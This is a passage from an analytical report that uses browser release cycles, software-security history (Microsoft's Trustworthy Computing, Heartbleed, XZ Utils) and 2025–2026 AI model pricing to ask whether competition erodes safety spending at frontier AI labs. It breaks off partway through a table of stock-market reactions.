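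Microsoft and Brave are also adopting the faster cycle, but both build their browsers from Chromium, so they have a practical reason to follow Google's schedule. Firefox does not use Chromium, and Mozilla announced its own change four months after Google did. That timing looks like a response to Chrome, though Mozilla also had reasons of its own. It had issued as many as six unscheduled or minor updates to a single version, and Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) presents the two-week cycle as a way to make these more predictable. Strong competition evidently does not force every company onto the same schedule, since Apple competes with Chrome but still releases major versions of Safari with its operating systems. News Wire's *Chrome now updates every two weeks* (2026) gives September 14 as the date for both Safari 27 and iOS 27.

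### More releases did not mean faster development

Major versions also became much smaller updates. Firefox grew by about 16% between versions 3.6 and 4.0, from 4.08 to 4.74 million lines of code. Version 9, five releases later, was about 1% smaller than version 4. Line counts miss rewritten code, but Khomh and colleagues also found that the new major versions added code at about the same rate as the old minor updates. The average gap between major releases fell from 13 months to eight weeks largely because Mozilla divided its work into smaller pieces.

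Mozilla released a new version of Firefox every six weeks but tested each one for 18 weeks. It could do this because it tested several versions at once, with each spending six weeks in each of three test channels. About 100,000 people used the first channel, a million the second and 10 million the third, compared with more than 100 million users of the finished browser. Frontier labs can also test several models at once, so a short gap between their releases does not by itself show that they tested the newer model too little.

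### What happened to Firefox's quality

Khomh and colleagues compared Firefox 3.6 and 4.0, which Mozilla developed on the old schedule, with versions 5 to 9. They covered releases from January 2010 to December 2011, including 7 major versions, 29 minor ones and 50 test versions. They studied one browser before and after the change, and its development team stayed largely the same, so they avoided many of the differences that complicate a comparison between Firefox and Chrome.

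Firefox sends Mozilla a report when it crashes, if the user agrees. The researchers used these reports to link bugs to particular versions. A version that stays in use for a year collects more bug reports than one that lasts six weeks, so they divided the number of bugs reported after each release by the length of its cycle.

They found no significant difference in bugs per day (p = 0.3) or in the median number of daily crashes (p = 0.73). But when Firefox did crash, it crashed sooner after the user opened it. They could not tell whether weaker testing or a few unusually serious bugs caused this.

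Developers took a median of 6 days to fix a bug on the new schedule, compared with 16 on the old one. But they fixed a smaller share of the bugs that people reported during testing. Reports also arrived at a higher average rate, 10.7 against 2.6, although the medians were close (1.8 and 1.6), which suggests that a few bursts of reports caused most of the gap between the averages.

The 6-day figure is weaker evidence of faster repairs than it appears, because it includes only bugs that developers had already fixed, and the newest versions had been out for only weeks or months when the study ended. Bugs that would take a year to fix could appear in the figures for the old versions but not for the new ones. The study also counted only bugs linked to crashes, so it could miss many other faults, including security holes. It had only two major versions on the old schedule, so finding no significant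 difference in bugs is not strong evidence that quality stayed the same.

Across 72,114 Firefox issue reports, fixes and improvements, once completed, took a median of 50 days longer to get into a release under the rapid schedule than under the old one. Mozilla wanted the opposite. The time changes spent in the test channels may partly explain the delay.

Testing also changed. Mantyla, Khomh and colleagues (2013), in *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, examined 312,502 runs of Firefox's mostly manual tests between 2006 and 2012 and found that testers covered a narrower range of the browser in each rapid release. Narrower testing is reasonable if little has changed since the last version, but it can miss a fault in a part that nobody expected the changes to affect.

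### Repairing faults after release

Faster releases left Mozilla less time to test Firefox, but they did less damage than might be expected because Mozilla could fix the browser after people had installed it. Users also moved to new versions sooner. Firefox 4 took nine weeks to account for half of all crash reports, while Firefox 7 took four. But almost 20% of users stayed on old versions for a long time, many of them in companies that could not test each update quickly enough. Mozilla later gave companies a version with a slower release schedule, and Google now offers them a version of Chrome on an eight-week schedule.

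By 2019 Mozilla could also limit the harm from a bad release by giving risky features to users gradually and switching them off remotely if something went wrong (*Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle*, 2019). These precautions take staff and planning, and frequent releases create other work. Mozilla sees about 30% more support questions in the first ten days after a typical release, and it warned volunteers in 2026 that shorter breaks between releases could lead to burnout.

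Rivalry can speed up releases without an equal loss of quality when a company can find and fix faults quickly and get the fixes to users before much harm occurs. A frontier lab can update or withdraw a closed model on its own servers, although it cannot undo harm the model has already caused. Open-weight developers cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

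## Did open-source competition make vendors spend more on security?

Spending on software security is the nearest precedent for spending on AI safety. In both cases, companies have to pay for the work before they release a product, the work can delay the release, and buyers can't easily see what it achieved. But security flaws mostly hurt a vendor's own customers, who can leave, while a dangerous AI model could hurt people who never chose to use it. Competition should therefore improve software security more than AI safety.

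Even for software, the evidence that open-source competition made vendors spend more on security is mixed. Microsoft spent much more on security in 2002, when customers could switch to free server software, but only after two destructive attacks. Economists disagree about whether vendors with more rivals fix flaws faster. And competition did very little to secure the free code that rival companies shared.

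### Microsoft and the worms of 2001

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network. Code Red, which appeared in July 2001, spread through a flaw in Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's program for running websites. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*. Microsoft had offered a patch for the flaw since June, but users rushed to download it only in August, according to Microsoft's *Editor's Note* on the attack. Nimda followed in September and spread by email as well as through IIS. Steve Lipner, who ran Microsoft's security response, described dealing with the two worms as "pretty awful and chaotic" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*.

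Within days of Nimda, the consulting firm Gartner told companies hit by both worms to look immediately into alternatives to IIS, naming the open-source Apache and the commercial server iPlanet. Its analyst John Pescatore conceded that these had security problems too, but IIS needed new patches "almost weekly", which made it more expensive to run (Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001)). Gartner seldom warned clients off a particular product, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*. Redmond Magazine's *Gartner IIS Analysis Off-Target, Say Some Experts* (2001) reported that other experts thought the advice was mistaken. But Apache was a real alternative, since it already ran more than half of the world's websites.

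By early October, the Windows division was reviewing its security tools and holding conference calls with important customers, as Cherry (2001) reported in *Get Secure, Stay Secure*. On January 15, 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, sent every employee a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". He called trustworthy computing the company's highest priority, and by it he meant software as dependable and secure as electricity or the telephone. He wrote that developers who had to choose between adding a feature and solving a security problem should choose security. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprinted the memo in full.

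In February, the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system, Windows Server 2003, so that developers could take security training and review the existing code (Directions on Microsoft (2002)). Lipner recalls that managers copied the idea from another Microsoft team, which had done nothing but security reviews and tests until its product looked good enough to ship. The Windows managers planned to stop for a month, but the review took nearly two months.

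*Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reports that the halt occupied 8,500 engineers and accounted for most of the $100 million or more that Microsoft spent on security in six months. That is roughly $6,000 per engineer per month, so the figure probably covers wages but not any sales Microsoft lost by releasing Windows later. Microsoft could easily afford it, since it made more than $1.5 billion in profit in a single quarter. Scott Charney, whom Microsoft hired to lead its security strategy, later gave PBS higher totals of more than $200 million for Windows Server 2003 alone and 11,000 developers across several products.

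The review had limits. Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) pointed out that it began two years into the development of Windows Server 2003, so developers were checking code they had written before security became a priority. Microsoft also focused on new products, although many customers would keep running old ones for years.

Still, the change lasted. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes a process that Microsoft adopted for software likely to come under attack. Developers work out how someone might attack a product while designing it, scan the code for errors while writing it, and then review and test it again. This is closer to what people want from AI labs than a single two-month review, because the work starts long before release.

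### Did the worms matter more than Apache?

Apache had been the most popular web server since 1996, and in that time Microsoft had not stopped Windows development to work on security, so competition from a strong free rival was evidently not enough by itself to make it do so.

Gates's memo doesn't mention Apache either. It cites computer viruses, the September 11 attacks and the need for customers' trust, and it names Linux only in a list of systems that also had flaws. The omission is weak evidence against competition as a motive, since a chairman has little reason to draw his whole staff's attention to a rival. Gates did worry that customers would refuse to use .NET, Microsoft's new platform for online services. They could refuse only if they had another option or were willing to wait.

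Microsoft's other products offer a better test. Its database, SQL Server, already had strong commercial and free competitors. Yet according to *Slammer Worm* (Cherry, 2003), it took another worm, Slammer, in January 2003 to make the SQL Server team rethink its approach. Cherry noted that customers feared each Microsoft product group might need its own crisis before they saw any benefit.

Desktop Windows was the opposite case, with serious attacks but hardly any competition. After the Blaster worm spread in August 2003, Microsoft moved many of its developers onto a free security update for Windows XP, even though this took people away from the next version of Windows. It released the update a year later. Customers could not easily leave, but they could put off buying new versions, so Microsoft still had sales to lose.

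These cases suggest that the worms did more than the rivals to change Microsoft's spending, though competition probably added to the pressure on its server business. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) acknowledges that Code Red and Nimda led some customers to reconsider its web server. Gartner's advice came so soon after Nimda that nobody can separate their effects, and Gartner would have had little to recommend without Apache and iPlanet.

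### Do vendors with more rivals patch faster?

Economists have studied this question with larger samples, using the time a vendor takes to patch a flaw as a measure of its effort. Patch time leaves out the work vendors do to prevent flaws before release, and it does not directly measure how much they spend.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) used differences in how many vendors each software flaw affected. It found that vendors patched faster when direct competitors shared the flaw, and also when vendors in other markets shared it.

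There are two plausible reasons. Customers can compare how quickly rival vendors respond to the same flaw and punish the slow ones. A published patch can also reveal the flaw to attackers, so the first vendor to patch puts pressure on all the others, whether or not they are competitors. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the research, estimated that comparison by customers brought patches forward by 52 days on average and the threat of disclosure by about 24. Vendors with 10% more sales also tended to release patches about two and a half days sooner.

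Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found that more competition among web browsers led to slower patching. The data cover 586 flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari that publishers learned of and patched between 2007 and 2016. Publishers took 100 days on average to patch a flaw. After controlling for the type and severity of the flaw, the age of the software, differences between publishers and the trend over time, Jo found that patches took about five days longer for each additional browser in the market. The number of browsers with more than 0.5% of the market ranged from four to eight, so the whole range corresponds to a difference of about 20 days.

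Jo's explanation is that publishers of free browsers compete on quality, and each can win fewer users by improving security when many others are trying to do the same. A monopolist would have no users to win and would invest nothing, so the argument favours having a few competitors over having none.

The result depends heavily on one company, because three quarters of the flaws were in Internet Explorer. The number of rivals also changed only a few times over the decade, and anything else that changed at the same time could have affected patching. But *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) again found faster patching in more concentrated markets, using data from 2009 to 2018.

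The pattern may be different for dominant browsers, with competition leading them to patch faster. Under one of the two statistical methods in Jo's 2017 paper, a browser with at least 40% of the market took about 21% longer to patch when it had one fewer rival. Under the other method, the difference was not statistically significant. The first method also implies that publishers took longer to patch more severe flaws, which contradicts Jo's other estimates, so the 21% estimate needs caution.

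The two lines of research disagree about whether more competition speeds up patching, but they measured different things and may both be right. Arora and colleagues studied many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003 and counted the vendors that shared a particular flaw. Jo counted all the significant browsers in the market, whether or not they had the flaw. A vendor may patch faster when customers can compare its response directly with a rival's, but not become more careful each time another company enters the market.

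Two other results in Jo's paper are weaker evidence for openness than they seem. Browsers whose engine, the part that displays web pages, was open source got patches more than 15 days sooner. But Internet Explorer was the only browser in the data without an open-source engine, so the difference may come from how Microsoft worked. Patches also came about 50 days sooner when the researchers who found a flaw disclosed it on schedule. But they usually disclosed flaws once a patch was available, so fast patching could have caused the prompt disclosure.

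### Why shared code got too little money

A company can win customers by making its own product safer than a rival's, but not by improving free code that both of them use. Suppose ten competitors rely on the same program, and a thorough security review would cost $2 million and save each of them $1 million. The review is worth $10 million to the group, but any company that paid for it alone would lose $1 million while its rivals got the improved code for free.

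OpenSSL, a free library that websites use to encrypt traffic, was in roughly this position. In April 2014, researchers revealed a flaw in it called Heartbleed. OpenSSL let one computer check a connection by sending a short message for the other computer to send back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not verify. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years, and about half a million websites were vulnerable.

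Google, Amazon and many of their competitors relied on OpenSSL. Yet the foundation that raised money for it had been receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations, and the project had one full-time developer. Contracts for support and custom work brought in more, but they paid for what particular customers wanted, and none covered a general search for old bugs.

Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support neglected projects. About a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years. Among other things, the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Rivals thus increased security spending by cooperating, but only after a failure that embarrassed all of them. Programmers also built two alternatives from OpenSSL's code, LibreSSL and Google's BoringSSL, but most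 websites stayed with OpenSSL.

Each product that contains shared code needs its own update, so a fix to that code does not protect everybody at once. *The Attack of the Clones* (2015) used data from 8.4 million computers to study patches for popular Windows programs. When two programs shared a flaw, their patches came out a median of 11 days and as much as 118 days apart, and the second program remained exposed until its own patch came out.

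Ten years after Heartbleed, XZ Utils was attacked deliberately. XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in many Linux systems, and Lasse Collin maintained it unpaid in his spare time. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years and gained authority to publish new versions. Meanwhile, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let its creator run commands on servers around the world.

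Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on PostgreSQL, discovered the backdoor in March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. It had reached mainly test versions of Linux systems, so it did little damage. Freund could investigate because he had access to the code, but no company had been checking it systematically. The attacker had exploited the project's shortage of labour by offering to do the work.

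Many maintainers are still in Collin's position. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business customers, 60% of maintainers were unpaid. Those who were paid were 55% more likely to follow important security practices, though Tidelift has an interest in that finding, and better-organised projects may find it easier to attract money. Companies put about $7.7 billion a year into open source, according to a 2024 estimate by the Linux Foundation, GitHub and Harvard researchers. But 86% of that was the labour of their own employees and contractors, who tend to work on what their employers need, so a small, widely used tool that no company regards as its own can still go without support.

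Better funding for developers also can't protect organisations that don't install the patches. In data on more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations from 2000 to 2018, 57% used server software with severe known flaws when a secure version was available. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax failed to patch a flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications. Attackers broke in two months after the patch came out and went on to steal data about 147 million people. Most of them had never chosen to do business with Equifax and could not take their data elsewhere.

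### When competition raised care

Competition did most to make vendors careful about security when customers could see a failure, suffered from it themselves and had a usable alternative. IIS met all three conditions in 2001. The worms made its weakness obvious, the companies running it had to repair the damage, and Apache could do much of the same work.

Visible failures mattered because buyers had few other ways to judge a product's security. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002), a guide to judging Microsoft's progress after the Gates memo, warned that progress in trustworthiness is harder to assess than performance or features. A vendor that spends more on preventing flaws may therefore gain no customers until a rival's product fails. So competition often raises security spending only after the damage has happened, as it did with IIS.

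The people harmed when Equifax lost their data had not chosen the software it used. Its business customers could have complained or left, but most of the people whose data it lost had no such power. The companies that used OpenSSL did suffer when it failed, but they shared the same weakness, so customers often gained no protection by switching to a competitor.

A usable alternative seems to have been helpful but not essential, since Microsoft also improved the security of desktop Windows without much competition. For a frontier lab, competitive pressure should be strongest over failures that its paying customers notice, such as a model leaking a bank's records or deleting a company's files. It should be much weaker when a customer gets what they asked for and uses it to harm someone else.

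## How much have open-weight models lowered what frontier labs charge?

Between June and November 2026, the price of Luna, OpenAI's cheapest line of models, fell by about 90%, while the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic became only 20% cheaper. Open-weight models can do most of the same work as the cheapest models, so competition from them was probably one cause of the large cuts there. It explains much less of the price cuts for the top models, where the two labs seem to have been responding mainly to each other. Nobody has measured the effect directly, since that would require knowing what the labs would have charged without open-weight rivals.

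### The price floor

Suppose a host rents a server for $24 an hour that generates 10,000 tokens a second across all users. That is 36 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $0.67 per million. If the host charges $2 per million, a competitor with the same weights can offer $1.50, and the undercutting can continue until the price barely covers the server. This is why Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, writes that the cost of renting chips limited the price of R1, whatever DeepSeek wanted to charge.

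The price floor depends on how well a host uses its server. If the server is busy only half the time, each million tokens costs $1.33. If it is busy all the time and better software doubles its speed, the cost falls to $0.33, and other hosts have to match that efficiency or lose money.

Closed models don't face this kind of undercutting. When OpenAI lowered two of its prices on July 30, 2026, Amazon's cloud service made the same cuts that day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026). *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) counted 16 competing hosts for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and models that are cheap to run may attract more hosts.

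Open-weight models change price more often than closed ones. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked usage-weighted prices on OpenRouter. In a typical week, models accounting for about 10.5% of open-weight usage changed price, compared with 0.9% for closed models. They also found that open-weight models cost 87–90% less than closed ones with similar test scores.

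Competition among hosts is far from perfect, though. Demirer and colleagues found large price differences between hosts of the same model, and differences in speed only partly explained them. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese service that routes requests to many hosts. They found that most hosts of popular models listed prices within 5% of the developer's own. Choosing a host for each request would still have cut the cost of one Qwen model by 37.8%, from 7,355 to 4,577 yuan for about 1.5 million requests. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells this routing, and the team did not check that every host's answers were equally good. But the result suggests that customers have to look for the lowest price and that many don't do so.

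A low price for open-weight models limits what a closed lab can charge, but only as far as customers regard the two as substitutes. Suppose an open-weight model does a programming task for $0.50, and a closed model's answer takes the programmer three fewer minutes to correct. At $60 an hour, those minutes are worth $3, so the customer would pay up to $3.50 for the closed model. If the companies hosting the open-weight model halve its price, this limit falls only to $3.25. If instead a better open-weight model reduces the difference to one minute, the limit falls to $1.50. Improvements in open-weight models can therefore lower the limit more than price cuts do. On simple tasks, where the answers are equally good, the closed lab can charge little more than the hosts.

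### From DeepSeek R1 to the cuts of 2026

DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's closest equivalent, o1-preview, cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. Eleven days later OpenAI released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, at $1.10 and $4.40, but it had announced that model in December, before R1 came out. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of the larger o3 by 80%, to $2 and $8, and attributed the cut to more efficient inference.

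These were exceptions, since most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, according to Demirer and colleagues, and new versions often cost the same as the ones they replaced. Anthropic charged almost the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The average price that OpenRouter customers paid per token stayed roughly level through 2025 because they kept moving to better models. Customers who were satisfied with an old level of ability saved a great deal, as the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of what GPT-4 had cost two years earlier.

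Anthropic made its first large price cut in November 2025, when it introduced Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of the previous version's price, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The previous Opus cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10 that month. Anthropic therefore had good reason to cut its price even without open-weight rivals.

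Most of the later cuts came within four months.

| Date | Model | Earlier price (input / output) | New price (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $15 / $75 | $5 / $25 |
| July 30, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| August 10 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 (planned) | $2 / $10 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 (for three months) |
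| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |

*Dollars per million tokens. For a new model, the earlier price is that of the version it replaced.*

Most of the dates come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). The Sonnet 5 entry is a cancelled increase. Anthropic had planned to raise the introductory price on September 1, but announced on August 10 that it would keep that price permanently (Anthropic, 2026).

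List prices leave out an important discount on text that a model rereads. An agent, a model that works through a long job in many steps, has to reread the earlier conversation at each step. Labs cache this text and charge less for rereading it. On September 1 Anthropic cut this charge for its Fable line from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens but left the line's main prices unchanged. Woolf estimates that the cut made coding agents 70–75% cheaper to run, based on cache reads making up 96–99% of what they use. The saving is smaller if that share refers to tokens rather than dollars. For example, a job with 97 million cached tokens, 2 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens would have cost $167 before the change and about $94 after it, a saving of 44%.

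### Open-weight rivals, closed rivals or cheaper inference?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are passing on savings from cheaper inference. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain their price cuts, because competition also affects how much of the saving customers get. A lab without competitors could keep much of it as profit. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist passes on half of any reduction in its costs.

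The July price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna is the best test because it applied to a model OpenAI had announced only five weeks earlier, whereas a new model can be cheaper because it is smaller. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits improvements at every level of its system but gives figures for only two. Rewritten software reduced the cost of serving the model by 20%, and other experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Even if these gains did not overlap, they would lower the cost of a token by only about 30%. The other improvements may make the full saving larger. But unless it was far larger, OpenAI either gave up a good part of its margin on Luna or had started with a very high one.

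OpenAI also cut the price of Luna, its cheapest model, by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%, but left the price of Sol, its most capable model, unchanged. If OpenAI had been passing on general savings, Sol should have become cheaper too. The pattern fits competition from open-weight models, which is strongest in routine work. Since April, DeepSeek had been selling its small V4 Flash model for $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Luna had cost seven times as much for input and 21 times as much for output. After the cut, it cost about 1.4 and 4.3 times as much. OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task included the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Woolf points out that at its old price Luna would have offered worse quality for the cost than V4 Pro.

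Competition from closed models may have contributed to Luna's price cut too. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* notes that the new price also put Luna in direct competition with Google's closed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions both cheap Chinese models and OpenAI's contest with Anthropic. Still, Luna's price cut is the strongest evidence that open-weight models forced a frontier lab to lower a price.

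The case is weaker for mid-range models. Anthropic's cancelled increase would have raised Sonnet 5 to exactly the price of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on July 16. It would also have made Sonnet more expensive than Terra, so competition from either model could have led Anthropic to cancel it. OpenAI's August discount on GPT-5.6 Sol made it cheaper than Anthropic's Opus 5 but still more expensive than Kimi K3, which suggests that OpenAI was responding more to Anthropic than to Moonshot.

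On September 22 Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and about an hour later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna (Willison, 2026). OpenAI could hardly have planned a response in an hour, though each lab may have expected the other to cut prices. GPT-6 Sol also had the same input price as another closed model, xAI's Grok 4.7, which had come out the day before at $2 for input and $6 for output. A week after GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and lowered its cache charge to 5% of the input price, the ratio Anthropic had just introduced with Opus 5.5. That looks like one closed lab matching another. In *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, likewise called it a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, although the article also mentions growing competition from cheaper open-weight models.

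There is little sign that open-weight models have pushed down prices at the top of the market. Anthropic kept Opus at $5 and $25 from November 2025 to September 2026, even though DeepSeek V4 came out in April and Kimi K3 in July. In May, according to VentureBeat, it cut the price of only the faster version of Opus. Opus 5 came out at the old price eight days after Kimi K3. Anthropic did cut Fable's price in November, soon after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Fable still cost four times as much as Kimi, down from five. The cut made more difference to how Fable's price compared with that of OpenAI's Astra, which had been the same.

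Closed models can also push down the prices of open-weight ones. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it charged $2 and $10, a third less than for Kimi K3. OpenAI had set the same price for GPT-6 Sol a month earlier, and Moonshot may have cut its price in response.

### Kimi K3 and the cost of a finished task

Open weights don't guarantee a low price. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, close to what frontier labs charged for some of their own models. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it needs a lot of expensive hardware, and few hosts can push down its price as easily as a small model's. It was also nearly as good as the best closed models, so Moonshot had less need to attract customers with a discount.

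Kimi K3 also wrote about 130 million output tokens on a standard set of tests run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The median for other models was about 63 million. Taboga used the cost of running all the tests to compare models on the same work.

| Model | Type | Input / output price | Cost of running all the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |
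| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5 / $25 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5 / $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2 / $6 | $640 |

*Token prices are in dollars per million. Figures from Taboga.*

Kimi's input tokens cost 40% less than GPT-5.6 Sol's and its output tokens 50% less, but running the tests on Kimi cost only 29% less. Kimi was also less than half as fast. The cheapest model in the table was closed. It was slightly less capable than Kimi, but testing it cost about a quarter as much. In July 2026, a customer could therefore save more money with some closed models than with the strongest open-weight one.

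Cost per task can also rise while the list price stays the same, so a record of list prices can miss increases as well as savings. The news site The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 cost 30–40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at identical token prices. Opus 5.5's tokens were 20% cheaper than Opus 5's, but Anthropic claimed that typical jobs cost about 40% less because the model also needed fewer tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*).

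### How much customers would save by switching

Nagle and Yue found that in 2025 customers often did not switch to open-weight models that were better and cheaper, which helps explain how closed labs could charge more for the same quality. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 0.75 on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 0.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and also did better on a coding test. On OpenRouter, Qwen3 cost $0.18 per million input tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

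Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that scored lower and cost more than some open model, and calculated the saving if everyone had switched. Average prices would have fallen by about 70%, and average test scores would have risen by 14%. In a market for model access estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025, the missed savings would total $24.8 billion. Their other methods gave totals between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

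The true saving is probably smaller. The calculation assumes that the open model would use as many tokens as the closed one, which can be very wrong, as Kimi K3 shows. It also compares models only on price and test scores, ignoring reliability, data protection and the work of switching. Some customers could also have saved money by moving to a cheaper closed model. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, so scaling up its figures adds a lot of uncertainty.

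In 2025 many customers of frontier labs were willing, whatever their reasons, to pay several times the open-weight price for a model that scored no better on tests. This gave the labs considerable pricing power, at least for a time.

### How strongly demand responds to price

Economists measure how buyers respond to price changes with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount sold for each 1% increase in price. It is normally negative, since a higher price means fewer sales. If it is between −1 and 0, a price cut reduces revenue because the extra sales don't make up for the lower price.

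Two studies of OpenRouter reached very different estimates of how much usage changes with price. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about −0.06. They concluded that closed labs keep their pricing power for important work. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −1.11, which means a 10% price cut brings about 12% more usage.

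The estimates differ mainly because the studies compared different things. Aubakirova and colleagues compared cheap models with expensive ones, which are usually better. That quality attracts customers and hides much of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues got −0.55 from a similar comparison among open-weight models, and −1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model, which kept quality nearly constant. For their final estimate of −1.11, they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and looked at what happened when a host's price changed relative to the others.

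The two elasticity estimates imply very different results for a decision like the Luna cut. With an elasticity of −1.11, an 80% price cut would increase usage sixfold and revenue by about 19%, although OpenAI would have to pay to serve the extra tokens. With an elasticity of −0.06, usage would grow by only 10% and revenue would fall by 78%. OpenAI presumably expected a much stronger response than −0.06 implies, or feared losing Luna's customers if it kept the old price.

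Neither figure describes a frontier lab's pricing power very well. If demand for a lab's model had an elasticity of −0.06, the lab could earn more by repeatedly raising its price, but OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite in 2026. The −1.11 estimate comes only from open-weight models and describes switching between hosts, not between a closed model and an open one.

The estimated elasticity of −1.11 also seems too low even for hosts. Under a standard formula, a seller maximises profit when its margin, as a share of the price, equals 1 divided by the elasticity (ignoring the minus sign). Here that implies a margin of 90%, so a host that pays $0.67 per million tokens would charge almost $7. Such margins are hard to believe in a market where Demirer and colleagues counted 90 hosts. Customers probably respond more to price over several months than from one day to the next, and OpenRouter's automatic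 choice of hosts may also distort the estimate.

A better test would measure how many customers switch from a closed model to an open-weight one when the price difference changes. This was hard to study in 2025 because closed prices hardly moved. The closest evidence comes from new releases. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new one grew, and rival models lost very little. On Microsoft's cloud service, most companies that tried several models still did more than 90% of their work with one of them. These customers were unlikely to switch models over a small price difference.

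Customers may be less loyal now. Woolf describes coding tools in which programmers can change models with a single setting, and says that the leading models have become hard to tell apart. On a service run by the software company Vercel, the average cost per token in October 2026 was 43% of its April level, though total spending had grown. That average combines the effects of price cuts and of customers moving to cheaper models, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Either would leave frontier labs with less revenue per token.

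## Who still profits when a strong model is free to download?

Frontier labs fund safety research and training from the same revenue and investment, so falling prices could leave less money for both. There is little sign of that yet. Open-weight models now account for most of the usage on one large marketplace, but usage of the frontier labs' models there has kept growing. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, according to accounts it published in October 2026 in preparation for selling shares to the public. But its profit margin is thin, and much of the money goes to the companies that supply its computing power.

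### How investors reacted to R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices give some idea of how investors expect a free model to affect each company's profits. Taboga compared price changes around two Chinese open-weight releases, DeepSeek R1 on January 20, 2025 and Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Investors took several days to react to R1, so he measured its effect from the market close on January 24 to the close on January 27. For Kimi K3 he used July 15 to July 17.

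| | Around R1 | Around Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
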